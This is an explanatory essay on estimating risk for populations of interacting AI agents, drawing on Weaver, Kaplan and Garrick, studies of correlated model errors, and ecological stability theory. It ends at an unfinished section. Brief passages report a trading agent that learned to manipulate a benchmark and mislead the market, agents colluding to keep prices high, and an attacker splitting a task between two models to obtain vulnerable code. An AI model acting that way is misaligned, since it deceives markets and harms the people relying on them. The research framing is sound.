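# Can AI risk be estimated when systems are neither simple nor statistically regular?

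## What did Weaver mean by organized complexity, and what is a risk estimate?

An AI agent is an AI system that observes an environment and acts in it with some autonomy, such as by buying things, writing code or sending messages. Companies now run many agents side by side, and the agents read one another's output or compete for the same goods. Agents whose actions affect one another, directly or through a shared environment, form a multi-agent system. People who operate, insure or regulate these systems want risk estimates, meaning statements of what can happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Engineers estimate the risk of a simple structure by calculating from known laws, and insurers estimate the risk of car accidents by counting them. Both methods are often hard to apply to interacting agents, because nobody can work out the agents' joint behaviour from the rules of one agent,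 and their errors need not cancel out.

Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed natural science at the Rockefeller Foundation, described this difficulty for science as a whole in *Science and Complexity* (1948). His essay sorts scientific problems into three kinds, by how many variables they have and how those variables are related.

### One table, four arrangements of balls

A problem of simplicity has two variables, or at most three or four. Physicists learned to solve such problems between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, and Weaver traced the telephone, the automobile and the hydroelectric plant to that success. Kauffman describes the method in *If, and, If So, How?*, a commentary on Weaver's essay. One picks the relevant variables, such as position and momentum, writes their laws of motion as differential equations, fixes the boundary conditions and the starting state, and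 integrates to get a trajectory. Weaver's example is a single ivory ball on a billiard table, whose position at any later time follows from its current position and motion.

Calculating the motion of two or three balls is surprisingly harder but still possible. In 1948, Weaver judged the problem unmanageable with ten or fifteen balls, as in pool, because following so many variables in detail took too much labour, not because the theory was lacking. A cheap computer can now follow fifteen balls through a break shot, but each collision magnifies small errors in the starting positions, so after enough collisions the calculation no longer matches the real table.

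The problem gets easier when there are millions of balls on a large table, which Weaver called the great surprise. No one can trace the history of one particular ball, but statistical mechanics gives useful answers to other questions, such as how many balls hit a stretch of rail per second, how far a ball travels on average before another hits it, and how many times per second a ball is hit on average. Weaver named this disorganized complexity. There are very many variables, and each one is erratic or wholly unknown, yet their averages are regular.

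A life insurance company depends on the same fact. It knows nothing about when any one customer will die, but it has dependable knowledge of how often deaths will occur. Weaver emphasized this case because physicists have an exact theory of how one ball strikes another, while nobody has anything like it for an accidental death. The averages are dependable anyway, and they become more so as the number of customers grows. Suppose each policyholder has a 1% chance of dying this year, independently of the others. With 1,000 policyholders, the company expects 10 deaths, give or take about 3 (one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread), an error of roughly 30%. With 100,000, it expects 1,000 deaths, give or take about 31, an error of roughly 3%.

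That calculation assumes the balls move independently, and in Weaver's last arrangement they don't. He lines them up in a row parallel to one rail, then starts them all moving along exactly parallel paths at right angles to the row. They never collide with each other, and they never touch two of the four rails. Formulas for balls moving haphazardly would wrongly predict steady collisions between balls and steady impacts on every rail. The number of balls has not changed, so the averages fail because the motion is organized, and this can happen even with a large population.

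Weaver's example of the parallel balls shows when statistics fail, but he did not mention that the problem is simple. No ball disturbs another, so the equation for one ball describes every ball. In a problem of organized complexity, the parts must be organized and also keep acting on one another.

### The price of wheat

Weaver called the hard kind of problem organized complexity, in which a sizable number of factors are interrelated into an organic whole. He wrote that science had gone from problems with two variables to problems with astronomical numbers of them, and had left a great middle region untouched. He also said that the moderate number of variables matters less than their organization, so "middle" is slightly misleading, though ecologists later studied much the same region as "medium-number systems."

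Weaver's plainest example is what the price of wheat depends on. He did not list the variables, but they include harvests, stocks, freight, tariffs, the prices of other grains, and what farmers and traders expect. These are too many for a law in two variables. They also affect one another, so they can't be treated like billiard balls moving at random. A high price this year leads farmers to plant more, which pushes next year's price down, and traders who expect this sell early. Weaver put currency stabilization in the same class, along with aging, the workings of the gene and the behaviour of a labour union. He wrote that to explain the union's behaviour, "something more is needed than the mathematics of averages".

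Weaver gave science fifty years to learn to deal with problems of organized complexity, and he hoped two products of the Second World War would help. One was the electronic computer, which he expected to make it possible to tackle problems that had been too complicated and, more importantly, to inspire new methods of analysis. The other was the "mixed team" of military operations analysis, which brought mathematicians, physicists and engineers together with physiologists, biochemists and psychologists. The English teams also included an endocrinologist and an X-ray crystallographer. A typical problem was how to convoy troops and supplies across the Atlantic. This meant working out whether convoys should be large or small, whether they should zigzag and stay exposed for longer or dash in a straight line, and how far a captain could rely on lookouts who were tired, sick or bored.

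Weaver reported that the teams got useful answers, though he gave no figures. They had to find the better plan, and people can often do that without being able to forecast how many ships will sink.

Computers did become a standard tool for the middle region. *Next-Generation Simulation Illuminates Scientific Problems of Organised Complexity* (2024) treats simulation as the way to study these problems and economics as a prominent case of them. But a faster computer only lets a modeller represent more interacting parts. It does not ensure that the modeller has given those parts the right rules, which is usually what matters for risk.

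### Three questions and a set of triplets

Most of risk analysis builds on the definition of risk in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, consultants who worked on nuclear safety, argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers for each scenario form a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is the scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets.

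Kaplan and Garrick defined a hazard as the same list without the probabilities. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. The distinction matters for AI because much of the measurement there covers only hazards. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that scores on tests of what a model can do are inputs to a risk estimate. The scores cannot be the estimate itself because they are not in units of harm or likelihood.

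Kaplan and Garrick also rejected the popular definition of risk as probability times consequence. Suppose a firm faces either a certain loss of $10,000 or a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million. Probability times consequence is $10,000 in both cases, but only the second loss could ruin the firm. They proposed instead sorting the scenarios by damage, adding up the probabilities starting from the worst, and plotting the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage. They defined risk as the whole curve, and reducing it to a single number loses information.

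One objection is that nobody can list every scenario. Critics had raised it against the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 analysis of nuclear accidents, saying they were worried about the scenarios missing from the list rather than those on it. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and added a category, "other", for everything the analysts had not thought of. They proposed to estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence is that no such event has happened yet, because any that had would already be on the list.

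A rate can be estimated for an event that has never been observed, but the estimate is only useful where there is a lot of experience. If events arrive at a constant rate φ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). An analyst who starts with no view about φ (a flat prior) can then be 95% confident that it is below about 3/T. After 300 reactor-years without an event, that bound is about 0.01 per reactor-year. After one year without an event in a new multi-agent system, it is only about three per year, which is close to knowing nothing. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same throughout, which is a poor assumption about AI.

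### Chance and lack of knowledge

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished two kinds of uncertainty that the word "likely" can express, frequency and probability. A frequency is the result that repeated trials would give, such as the share of heads in 10,000 tosses. A probability is a degree of belief. To define its scale, they imagined a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has in drawing number 632 or lower.

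A coin shows why one needs both. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times and found it fair gives heads a probability of one half, and so does someone who has been told that a coin is badly bent but not which way. The first person's uncertainty comes entirely from chance, so further tosses will not reduce it. The second person mostly lacks knowledge, and twenty tosses would change their estimate. Kaplan and Garrick therefore put a probability distribution over the frequency. The analyst draws a family of risk curves instead of one, and can say, for instance, "I am 90% confident that damage this bad occurs no more often than once in fifty years."

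Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, and Touzet and colleagues argue that it makes up most of the uncertainty about advanced AI. The historical record is short, and outside researchers often lack access to the models. Developers train these systems instead of designing them part by part, so they have no blueprint to reason from. Observing a model in the laboratory gives little certainty about how it will behave elsewhere or with other models. Research could in principle reduce all of this uncertainty, but a single figure for an AI risk, given without a range, hides most of what its author doesn't know.

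### Four strengths of answer

An analyst who cannot justify a single figure may still be able to give a weaker answer. Paté-Cornell (1996), for example, distinguished six levels of treating uncertainty in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*. For populations of AI agents, four strengths of answer are enough. Suppose a company runs a thousand purchasing agents and worries that they might all bid up the same supplier's prices at once.

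- A probability: "There is a 2% chance of this in the coming year."
- A range: "The chance is somewhere between 0.1% and 20%."
- A ranking: "It is likelier if all the agents run on one model than if they run on five."
- A list of possible failures: "This could happen, and so could these six other things."

The list is what Kaplan and Garrick call a hazard, and their family of curves gives the range. Qualitative assessments tend to produce rankings; a Hoover Institution paper on quantitative risk analysis describes their results as adjectives, such as "small" or "bigger than" another risk. Official practice often falls between numbers and adjectives. The UK's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues use as an illustration, scores threats such as pandemics and cyber attacks and places them on a grid of likelihood against impact.

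The four do not form a strict hierarchy. Kaplan and Garrick showed that an analyst can know two risk curves completely and still be unable to rank them, because one design has more small accidents and the other has more large ones. Ranking them requires a value judgement about how much worse a large accident is. Analysts can also sometimes rank two plans without being able to state the absolute risk of either, as with the convoys. A ranking may be enough to choose between two designs.

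### A property of the system, or of the question?

Weaver wrote about problems, while writers on AI mostly write about complex systems. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, classes AI systems and the societies around them as complex systems, for which methods that examine components in isolation fail. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that complex systems differ in kind from merely complicated ones because their varied, adapting actors are coupled non-linearly, not because of scale alone. This is also the lesson of the parallel balls. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Weaver's three kinds of problem and connects them to research on industrial accidents that attributes failures more to tight coupling and inadequate control than to single faulty parts.

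Whether statistics can answer a question about a complex system depends on the question as well as the system. On Weaver's table with millions of balls, the path of one chosen ball can't be predicted, but the rate of impacts on the rail is easy to estimate. The common shorthand in AI safety that complex systems are too organized for statistics is partly right, but taken literally it would rule out estimates that people make successfully every day. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019) makes the more careful claim that standard methods fail when their users underestimate interdependence.

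Rosen (1977) went further in *Complexity and System Descriptions*, arguing that a system's complexity reflects our capabilities to interact with it, and changes as they change, rather than being intrinsic to the system. The example of the fifteen pool balls partly supports this, since computers turned an unmanageable problem into a routine one. Casti (1985), in *On System Complexity*, gave the example of a ballpoint pen, which is simple to a person who can only write with it and complex to a chemical engineer who can also analyse the plastic, the ink and the design of the tip. *Concept and Definition of Complexity* (2008) agrees that complexity depends on the observer or context, but adds that it can be well defined within a given application.

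The opposite view, that complexity belongs to the system, has fewer explicit defences than one might expect. *From Knowledge, Knowability and the Search for Objective Randomness*, for example, assumes it and sets the observer's difficulties aside. There is still a good argument for this view. Whether the balls collide does not depend on who is asking, and the couplings between parts are facts about the system that determine which questions will be hard. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adopts a definition by the social scientist Herbert Simon, in which many parts interact in a non-simple way, so that inferring the properties of the whole from those of the parts is "not a trivial matter". This definition fits both views, because the interaction is part of the system, while the inference is made by an observer and always concerns a particular property.

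A risk estimate has to start by specifying what is being predicted, because predictability varies so much within a single system. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were at their most-visited location 70% of the time, so guessing that location would be right equally often. The same societies produced the 2008 financial crisis, which the paper gives as an example of events thought to be impossible to predict in any meaningful sense. Hofman and colleagues also took one month of Twitter posts and one fixed model of how widely a post spreads, and varied only the details of the task and the scoring. One defensible set of choices would let a researcher call the predictions extremely accurate, while another left 60% of the variation unexplained. Part of that gap arises because the two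 scores measure different things, but it is still a good reason to distrust any claim that a system "is predictable" if the claim doesn't specify what is being predicted.

A numerical example with the thousand purchasing agents shows the same split. Suppose that on an ordinary day each agent has a 1% chance of making a costly mistake, independently of the rest, so about ten do, give or take three. Suppose also that on one day in a thousand, something they all share goes wrong and every agent fails together. (Such correlated behaviour has specific causes in AI systems.) If the company keeps a log for a year, there is a 69% chance that it will contain no collapse. That chance would be 96% if collapses came once in ten thousand days, and 100% if they never came. A manager with a clean log can therefore estimate the ordinary error rate well, but can only place the rate of collapse somewhere between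 zero and about one day in 120.

Even that range understates the uncertainty, because it assumes a fixed rate of collapse. Under real organized complexity, the agents respond to one another and to the changes the manager makes after reading the log, so the rate changes too. A longer log therefore partly records how the population behaved before it changed.

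## When do the errors of many AI agents fail to cancel out?

A life insurer's forecasts improve as customers join because one customer's death is almost unrelated to another's. A company that adds AI agents gets the same benefit only if the agents' errors are similarly unrelated. Those errors are often correlated, and even a small correlation can make their average much harder to predict.

### The error that averaging leaves behind

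Suppose N purchasing agents each estimate the fair price of a part, and the company acts on the mean of their estimates. Each agent's error has variance σ² (the square of its standard deviation). The average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always match.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances between all pairs. Here there are N variances of σ² each, and N(N − 1) ordered pairs with a covariance of ρσ² each. Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the mean:

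Var(mean) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As agents join, the term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero, but the total cannot fall below ρσ², which does not contain N.

Suppose a single agent is typically off by $10. If a thousand agents err independently, their mean is typically off by 32 cents. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is just 0.1, the mean is typically off by $3.18, and using a million agents only reduces that to $3.16.

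The same fact can be put as an effective number of agents, meaning how many independent agents would give an equally good average:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, the equivalent number of independent agents approaches 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.1, ten agents are equivalent to about five independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to about nine, and no population is equivalent to more than ten. The formula covers only the spread of the errors. If every agent also overestimates prices by 5%, averaging their estimates doesn't remove that error.

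### How correlated are AI models?

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested the averaging argument on Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

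They then split each error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varies from answer to answer. The shared part made up about 91% of the variance, so averaging thirty copies reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.1 independent ones would. The varying parts were uncorrelated, as the averaging argument requires, but they made up only about 9% of the variance, so averaging them out removed little of the error.

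Three rounds of debate between copies of the same model cut the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged, so the copies looked more reliable without becoming so. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of just one of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

These were fairly small models, but larger models from competing companies also make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation of their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect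 fewer than one such item. The human majority view may itself be debatable on some of those 51, so the models may not have been wrong on all of them, but all nine did disagree with the majority.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges built from five small models. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were more capable and were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. These three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

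Models' errors seem to become more correlated as the models become more accurate. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate pairs shared more of their mistakes, even when the two had different developers and architectures. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement on wrong answers to legal questions. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

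None of this establishes why the models err together. Similar training data would produce the pattern, but so would a question with one tempting wrong option, which might well fool people too. The variance formula gives the same floor in both cases, but the cause matters for the remedy, since changing the model won't help much if the question is the problem.

### One trigger, a hundred failures

An operator may care more about the chance that many agents fail at once than about the accuracy of an average. Correlation between the agents' errors affects that chance far more than it affects the average's accuracy.

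If 100 agents each fail in 1% of trials, independently of one another, ten or more fail together about once in 13 million trials. But suppose half of each agent's failures come from one shared trigger, such as a faulty update, that stops all of them. That trigger occurs in 0.5% of trials, so ten or more agents fail together about once in 200 trials. The average number of failures per trial is still one, and each agent still fails 1% of the time, so testing a single agent would not distinguish the two cases.

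This is the common-shock model, which *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) borrows from reliability engineering. Engineers also build common-cause failures into event trees. A component's beta factor is the share of its failures that have a common cause, and in the example it is one half. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that engineers expect beta factors of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics. For a panel as correlated as Kohli's, they calculate an upper limit of 0.46.

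Unfortunately, the correlation doesn't determine the chance of mass failure either. The table works this out for four populations of 100 agents.

| What the agents share | One agent's failure rate | ρ | Ten or more fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0 | 1 in 13 million | practically never |
| A trigger that stops every agent and causes 1% of each agent's failures | 1% | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
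| A trigger that stops every agent and causes half of each agent's failures | 1% | 0.50 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| A trigger that stops each agent with a 50% chance and causes all failures | 1% | 0.50 | 1 in 50 | practically never |

When ρ is 0.01, averaging over the hundred agents still reduces error about as much as averaging over fifty independent ones, but mass failure is more than a thousand times as likely as it would be if the agents were independent. The two populations with ρ at 0.50 have the same failure rate, but one occasionally loses all its agents, while the other loses about half of its agents four times as often. An operator therefore can't determine from ρ alone which of these outcomes to prepare for.

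### Many agents, few models

Shared triggers are plausible because many agents run on few models, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. A flaw in one family can affect every product built on it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that agents can also inherit the same bias from shared training data or from a shared reward model, which scores their behaviour during training.

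There is some model diversity within individual products. In a survey reported by *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 59% of deployed agents used more than one model. But the teams mostly did so to cut costs, cover different functions or keep old workflows running after an upgrade. A second model that handles a different step doesn't back up the first, and it may add another way for the chain to fail.

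Kim and colleagues simulated monoculture in a job market where twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm instead ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. That difference overstates the harm, because all the firms were filling the same job and some applicants were presumably unsuited to it. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that monoculture can help applicants on average, since a similar number get hired and those with several offers can choose between them. As with the hundred agents, the average can stay the same while the bad outcomes are concentrated on fewer occasions or fewer people.

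### When better models agree on a mistake

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the variance formula to trading. It splits each agent's trade into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value by pushing the price towards that value. The remainder is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend. The remainders cancel out across agents when they are unrelated, but push the price in the same direction when they are correlated.

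The correlation was measured by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the price gap, recent momentum, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model's five answers per scenario were averaged, its corrective part was removed, and the remainders were compared for all 21 pairs of models. The correlation rose with the models' scores on general capability tests, but having the same developer made no significant difference. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of similar models could not bring it below 0.010. That implies a ρ of about one half, so the average remainder of even a very large mixed population would vary about as much as that of two independent models.

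Ross and colleagues then put agents into a simulated market for one asset, alongside noise traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. All the agents in each run used the same model, and the researchers tried three models in turn. For every model, the average pricing error fell steadily as agents replaced noise traders, because the agents agreed on an accurate signal. Correlated agents are therefore not always a danger, although the researchers also report more instability at the peaks.

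The result reversed when the agents shared bad information. In every round, each agent read eight comments claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. Pricing error rose as agents replaced noise traders, reaching five to seven times the baseline when no noise traders were left. Every order moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders did when they were misleading, which is worse than guessing.

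This is good evidence that shared information can turn a helpful population into a harmful one, but the evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs and the pairs are not independent observations. Ross and colleagues showed that the correlation ρ rises with capability, but the floor is the product of ρ and σ², and they acknowledge that a more capable model may have a smaller σ². The floor therefore doesn't necessarily rise with capability.

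The market runs were also few, with five random seeds per condition for the accurate signal and three for the comments. The misleading comments told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they obeyed a bad source. Ross and colleagues varied the share of agents in the market but not the population size, which they list as a test still to be done. They call it "an open empirical question" whether the same dynamics arise outside their single simulated asset.

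A second simulation had a similar result with a different cause. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found that one fake headline crashed their simulated market in every run with 400 agents. In another case, with no fake news, agents that sold whenever prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Each agent's sales lowered the price that the others were reacting to. This kind of correlation arises only when the agents interact, so even a careful comparison of their separate answers would miss it.

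### Why testing one agent is not enough

Correlation is a property of pairs of agents, so testing a single agent cannot measure it. Such a test also misses problems that arise when agents interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough catalogue of these problems. It distinguishes three failure modes by the agents' objectives and what their designers intended.

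Miscoordination means agents with the same goal fail to act compatibly. Conflict means agents with different goals end up with an outcome where some could have done better without making the others worse off. Collusion means agents cooperate where they should compete, for instance by keeping prices high.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with two driving agents that must make way for an ambulance. They trained one on the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together, the specialized agents failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the untrained versions. Testing each agent only among drivers from its own country would not have revealed this failure, because each rule works where everyone follows it.

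Hammond and colleagues then list seven risk factors, which can lead to any of the three failures:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't. A trading agent trained only to maximize profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and mislead the rest of the market.
- Network effects: small faults grow as they pass between agents. After a model had rewritten news articles eight times in succession, the share of factual questions that a reader model could answer from them fell from about 96% to under 60%.
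- Selection pressures: competition or imitation favours some behaviours over others. When successful strategies passed to the next generation of agents, one model's population stayed cooperative and another's became less so.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents react to each other's reactions. In the flash crash of May 2010, US stocks lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading algorithms contributed to the fall.
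- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or they make threats that nobody can call off.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: attackers combine agents. Two models that each produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time did so 43% of the time when an attacker split the task between them.

In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this catalogue is a list of hazards, since it has no probabilities. Its evidence is also uneven. Several of the experiments used models that are now years old, and Hammond and colleagues say they know of no case of emergent agency among advanced AI agents that poses an obvious risk. But the catalogue does show that agents that behave as intended on their own can still do harm together.

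Using more varied agents, the obvious remedy for correlated errors, can make shared mistakes less likely but coordination failures more likely. The driving agents failed because they were different. If they had shared a model and a rule, they would have cleared the road, but they would also have shared any flaw in that model. Which risk matters more depends on whether the agents mainly need to check each other's work or coordinate their actions.

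The right theory also depends on the population of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching curriculum *Large and Complex Systems of Agents* suggests game theory when a few agents have a lot at stake in each interaction, and complex systems theory when there are very many interactions that each matter little.

### When ordinary statistics work

Many agent populations resemble the insurer's customers. For example, a thousand agents might each answer a different customer's question without seeing one another's work. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that copies of one model err together on the same question. Across different questions, their errors fall in different directions and largely cancel, apart from the model's overall bias. An operator can then estimate next month's error rate from last month's, even though all the agents run on one model. Errors fail to cancel when many agents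 face the same question at the same time, as when one headline reaches every trader.

Variety among judges can also make their errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between the capable judges and the small ones. Adding five small judges to six capable ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But more independence did not guarantee better decisions. On the same test, the mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

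One way for an operator to test whether its agents' errors cancel out is to give teams of different sizes the same tasks and plot the variance of the team's average error against 1/N, where N is the number of agents in the team. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a line A + B/N to such data. On this line, the variance stays above A however many agents are added, so averaging works if A is close to zero.

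Another test is to count how many agents fail on each task and compare the counts with what independence predicts. Kohli did this by shuffling each judge's errors among tasks of similar difficulty, which keeps each judge's error rate but breaks any link between judges. The average correlation was 0.06 in the shuffled records and 0.39 in the real ones. Counting is better than relying on the correlation ρ alone because it shows whether tens or hundreds of agents fail together. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors concentrate in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority's decisions get worse.

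Both measurements use the agents' separate answers, so the operator should also run the same tasks with the agents connected and with them working separately. If failures cluster only when the agents are connected, the interaction is the cause. Giving all the agents the same false report, as Ross and colleagues did, tests for failures that ordinary tasks may never trigger.

As with the manager's clean log, rare triggers are the hardest part to measure, and adding agents does not help. Observing a hundred agents for 200 days provides 20,000 agent-days of evidence about individual failures, but only 200 days in which to see a trigger that affects all the agents at once. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) makes the related point that an operator who knows failures are correlated still does not know what level of reliability to promise.

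The measurements also go out of date. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that the pattern of correlation can change suddenly. A company whose thousand agents all run on one developer's model would have to repeat the tests after every update, because each update changes all thousand at once.

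## What did ecology learn about predicting interacting populations?

A lake with a hundred species that eat, shade and infect one another is neither simple nor statistically regular, like the price of wheat in Weaver's example. Ecologists have studied such communities for more than fifty years and have compared some of their risk estimates with what happened.

### Choosing a level

The systems writer Gerald Weinberg called these cases medium-number systems. *The Law of Medium Numbers* (Cook, 2010) describes them as too large to study exactly and too small to study statistically. Under Weinberg's law, we should regularly expect "large fluctuations, irregularities, and discrepancy with any theory" in such systems.

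Two books proposed a way around the law. Allen and Starr (1982) titled the first part of *Hierarchy* "A Theory for Medium Number Systems", and O'Neill, DeAngelis and colleagues (1987) developed the idea in *A Hierarchical Concept of Ecosystems*. An ecologist can choose the level and time scale of the question so that most of the variables drop out, because processes in an ecosystem run at very different speeds.

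Suppose a forester wants to know how much wood a forest will hold in twenty years. Leaves open and close their pores within minutes, so the forester needs only their average behaviour. Soil forms over centuries, so the forester can treat it as constant. That leaves a handful of variables that change over years, such as how fast trees grow, die and seed, so the problem is close to one of simplicity.

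LibreTexts' *Role of theory*, a chapter of an ecology textbook, points out that no complete mathematical theory covers the inside of a single organism. But populations are simpler to describe than individuals, because the description leaves out details such as heartbeats and the firing of neurons.

The method works only when the variables change at very different speeds and continue to do so. Bark beetles live for a year or two, but within a few summers an outbreak can kill trees that took a century to grow. The outcome then depends on the beetle population, a fast variable that the forester had averaged out. In a lake where the species all have similar lifespans and feed on one another, no choice of time scale lets an ecologist ignore half of them.

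O'Neill later raised a more basic problem in *Is It Time to Bury the Ecosystem Concept?* He argued that the concept rests on an analogy with machines, which fits poorly with systems that adapt and may operate far from equilibrium. Unlike a gearbox, whose parts and their relative speeds stay the same, a forest can gain a new pest.

### How much interaction can a community bear?

In 1972, Robert May, a physicist who had moved into ecology, averaged over all possible communities instead of over the species in one community.

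May started with S species at equilibrium. After a disturbance, each species would return to equilibrium on its own at a rate he set to 1. He then let each species affect each other species with probability C, called the connectance. He drew the strength of each effect at random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. A small disturbance x then changes according to dx/dt = Mx, where the matrix M lists all the effects. The community is stable if every small disturbance dies out, which requires all the eigenvalues of M to have negative real parts.

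For large S, the eigenvalues fill a disc centred on −1 with a radius of σ√(SC). They all stay below zero if the radius is less than 1, so a random community is almost surely stable when

σ√(SC) < 1

and almost surely unstable when σ√(SC) is above 1. Roughly speaking, about SC others act on each species. Their random pushes partly cancel, so the combined push grows with the square root of their number, and the community becomes unstable when that push outweighs each species' own tendency to return.

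With 100 species and a connectance of 0.1, SC is 10, so σ must stay below 1/√10, or about 0.32. With 400 species and the same connectance, the limit halves to about 0.16. Large communities go abruptly from nearly always stable to nearly never stable as σ crosses the limit. This result surprised ecologists, most of whom believed that ecosystems with more species were more stable.

May could use statistics on a medium-number system because he treated the effects of species on one another as random draws. A community of 100 species has 9,900 possible effects, and that many random draws have regular properties as a group. In Weaver's terms, he assumed that the interactions were disorganized. His criterion therefore gives the share of random communities that are stable rather than the probability that a particular lake is stable.

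May himself found signs that the arrangement of links affects stability. In computer experiments by two earlier researchers, communities of 12 species with a connectance of 15% were essentially never stable. With the same connectance but all links confined to three separate blocks of four species, 35% of the communities were stable.

Forty years later, in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2012) worked out how much the arrangement matters. They paired each species' effect on another with the other's effect on it. In a predator–prey pair, one species gains and the other loses, while in a mixture of competition and mutualism, both species in a pair lose or both gain. If τ is the correlation between the paired effects, the stability criterion becomes σ√(SC)(1 + τ) < 1. The review *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) also gives this general form.

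If the strengths follow a normal distribution, τ is −2/π (about −0.64) for predators and prey, and about +0.64 for the mixture. Predator–prey pairs are steadier because their feedback counteracts changes in either population. When hares multiply, lynxes multiply too and bring the hares back down. Between two competitors, a gain for one weakens the other, which helps the first gain more.

The table applies Allesina and Tang's criteria to May's example, with a connectance of 0.1 throughout. The last column shows the largest community that was stable in at least half of 1,000 random trials in their simulations.

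| Pattern of interactions | Limit on σ with 100 species | Largest stable community with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey | 0.87 | 314 species |
| Random | 0.32 | 50 species |
| Competition | 0.20 | 17 species |
| Mixture of competition and mutualism | 0.19 | 17 species |
| Mutualism | 0.13 | 16 species |

The predator–prey, random and mixed communities can contain the same effects of one species on another, paired differently, so an analyst who measured only the number of species, how many of them interact and how strongly could not tell whether the community was stable.

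Finer structure also affects stability. When Allesina and Tang arranged predator–prey pairs according to a standard model of food webs instead of at random, the largest stable community shrank from 314 species to 149. Ecologists had expected the realistic arrangement to be more stable. Allesina and Tang suggest that real webs may persist because of how structure and interaction strength combine, for example if predators with many kinds of prey affect each kind only weakly.

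All these criteria concern small disturbances near an equilibrium, but Allesina and Tang acknowledge that natural systems probably operate far from one. An unstable community may also cycle, or lose a few species and settle down, rather than collapse. The criteria are good for ranking designs, but they don't give the probability of losing any particular species.

### Putting a probability on extinction

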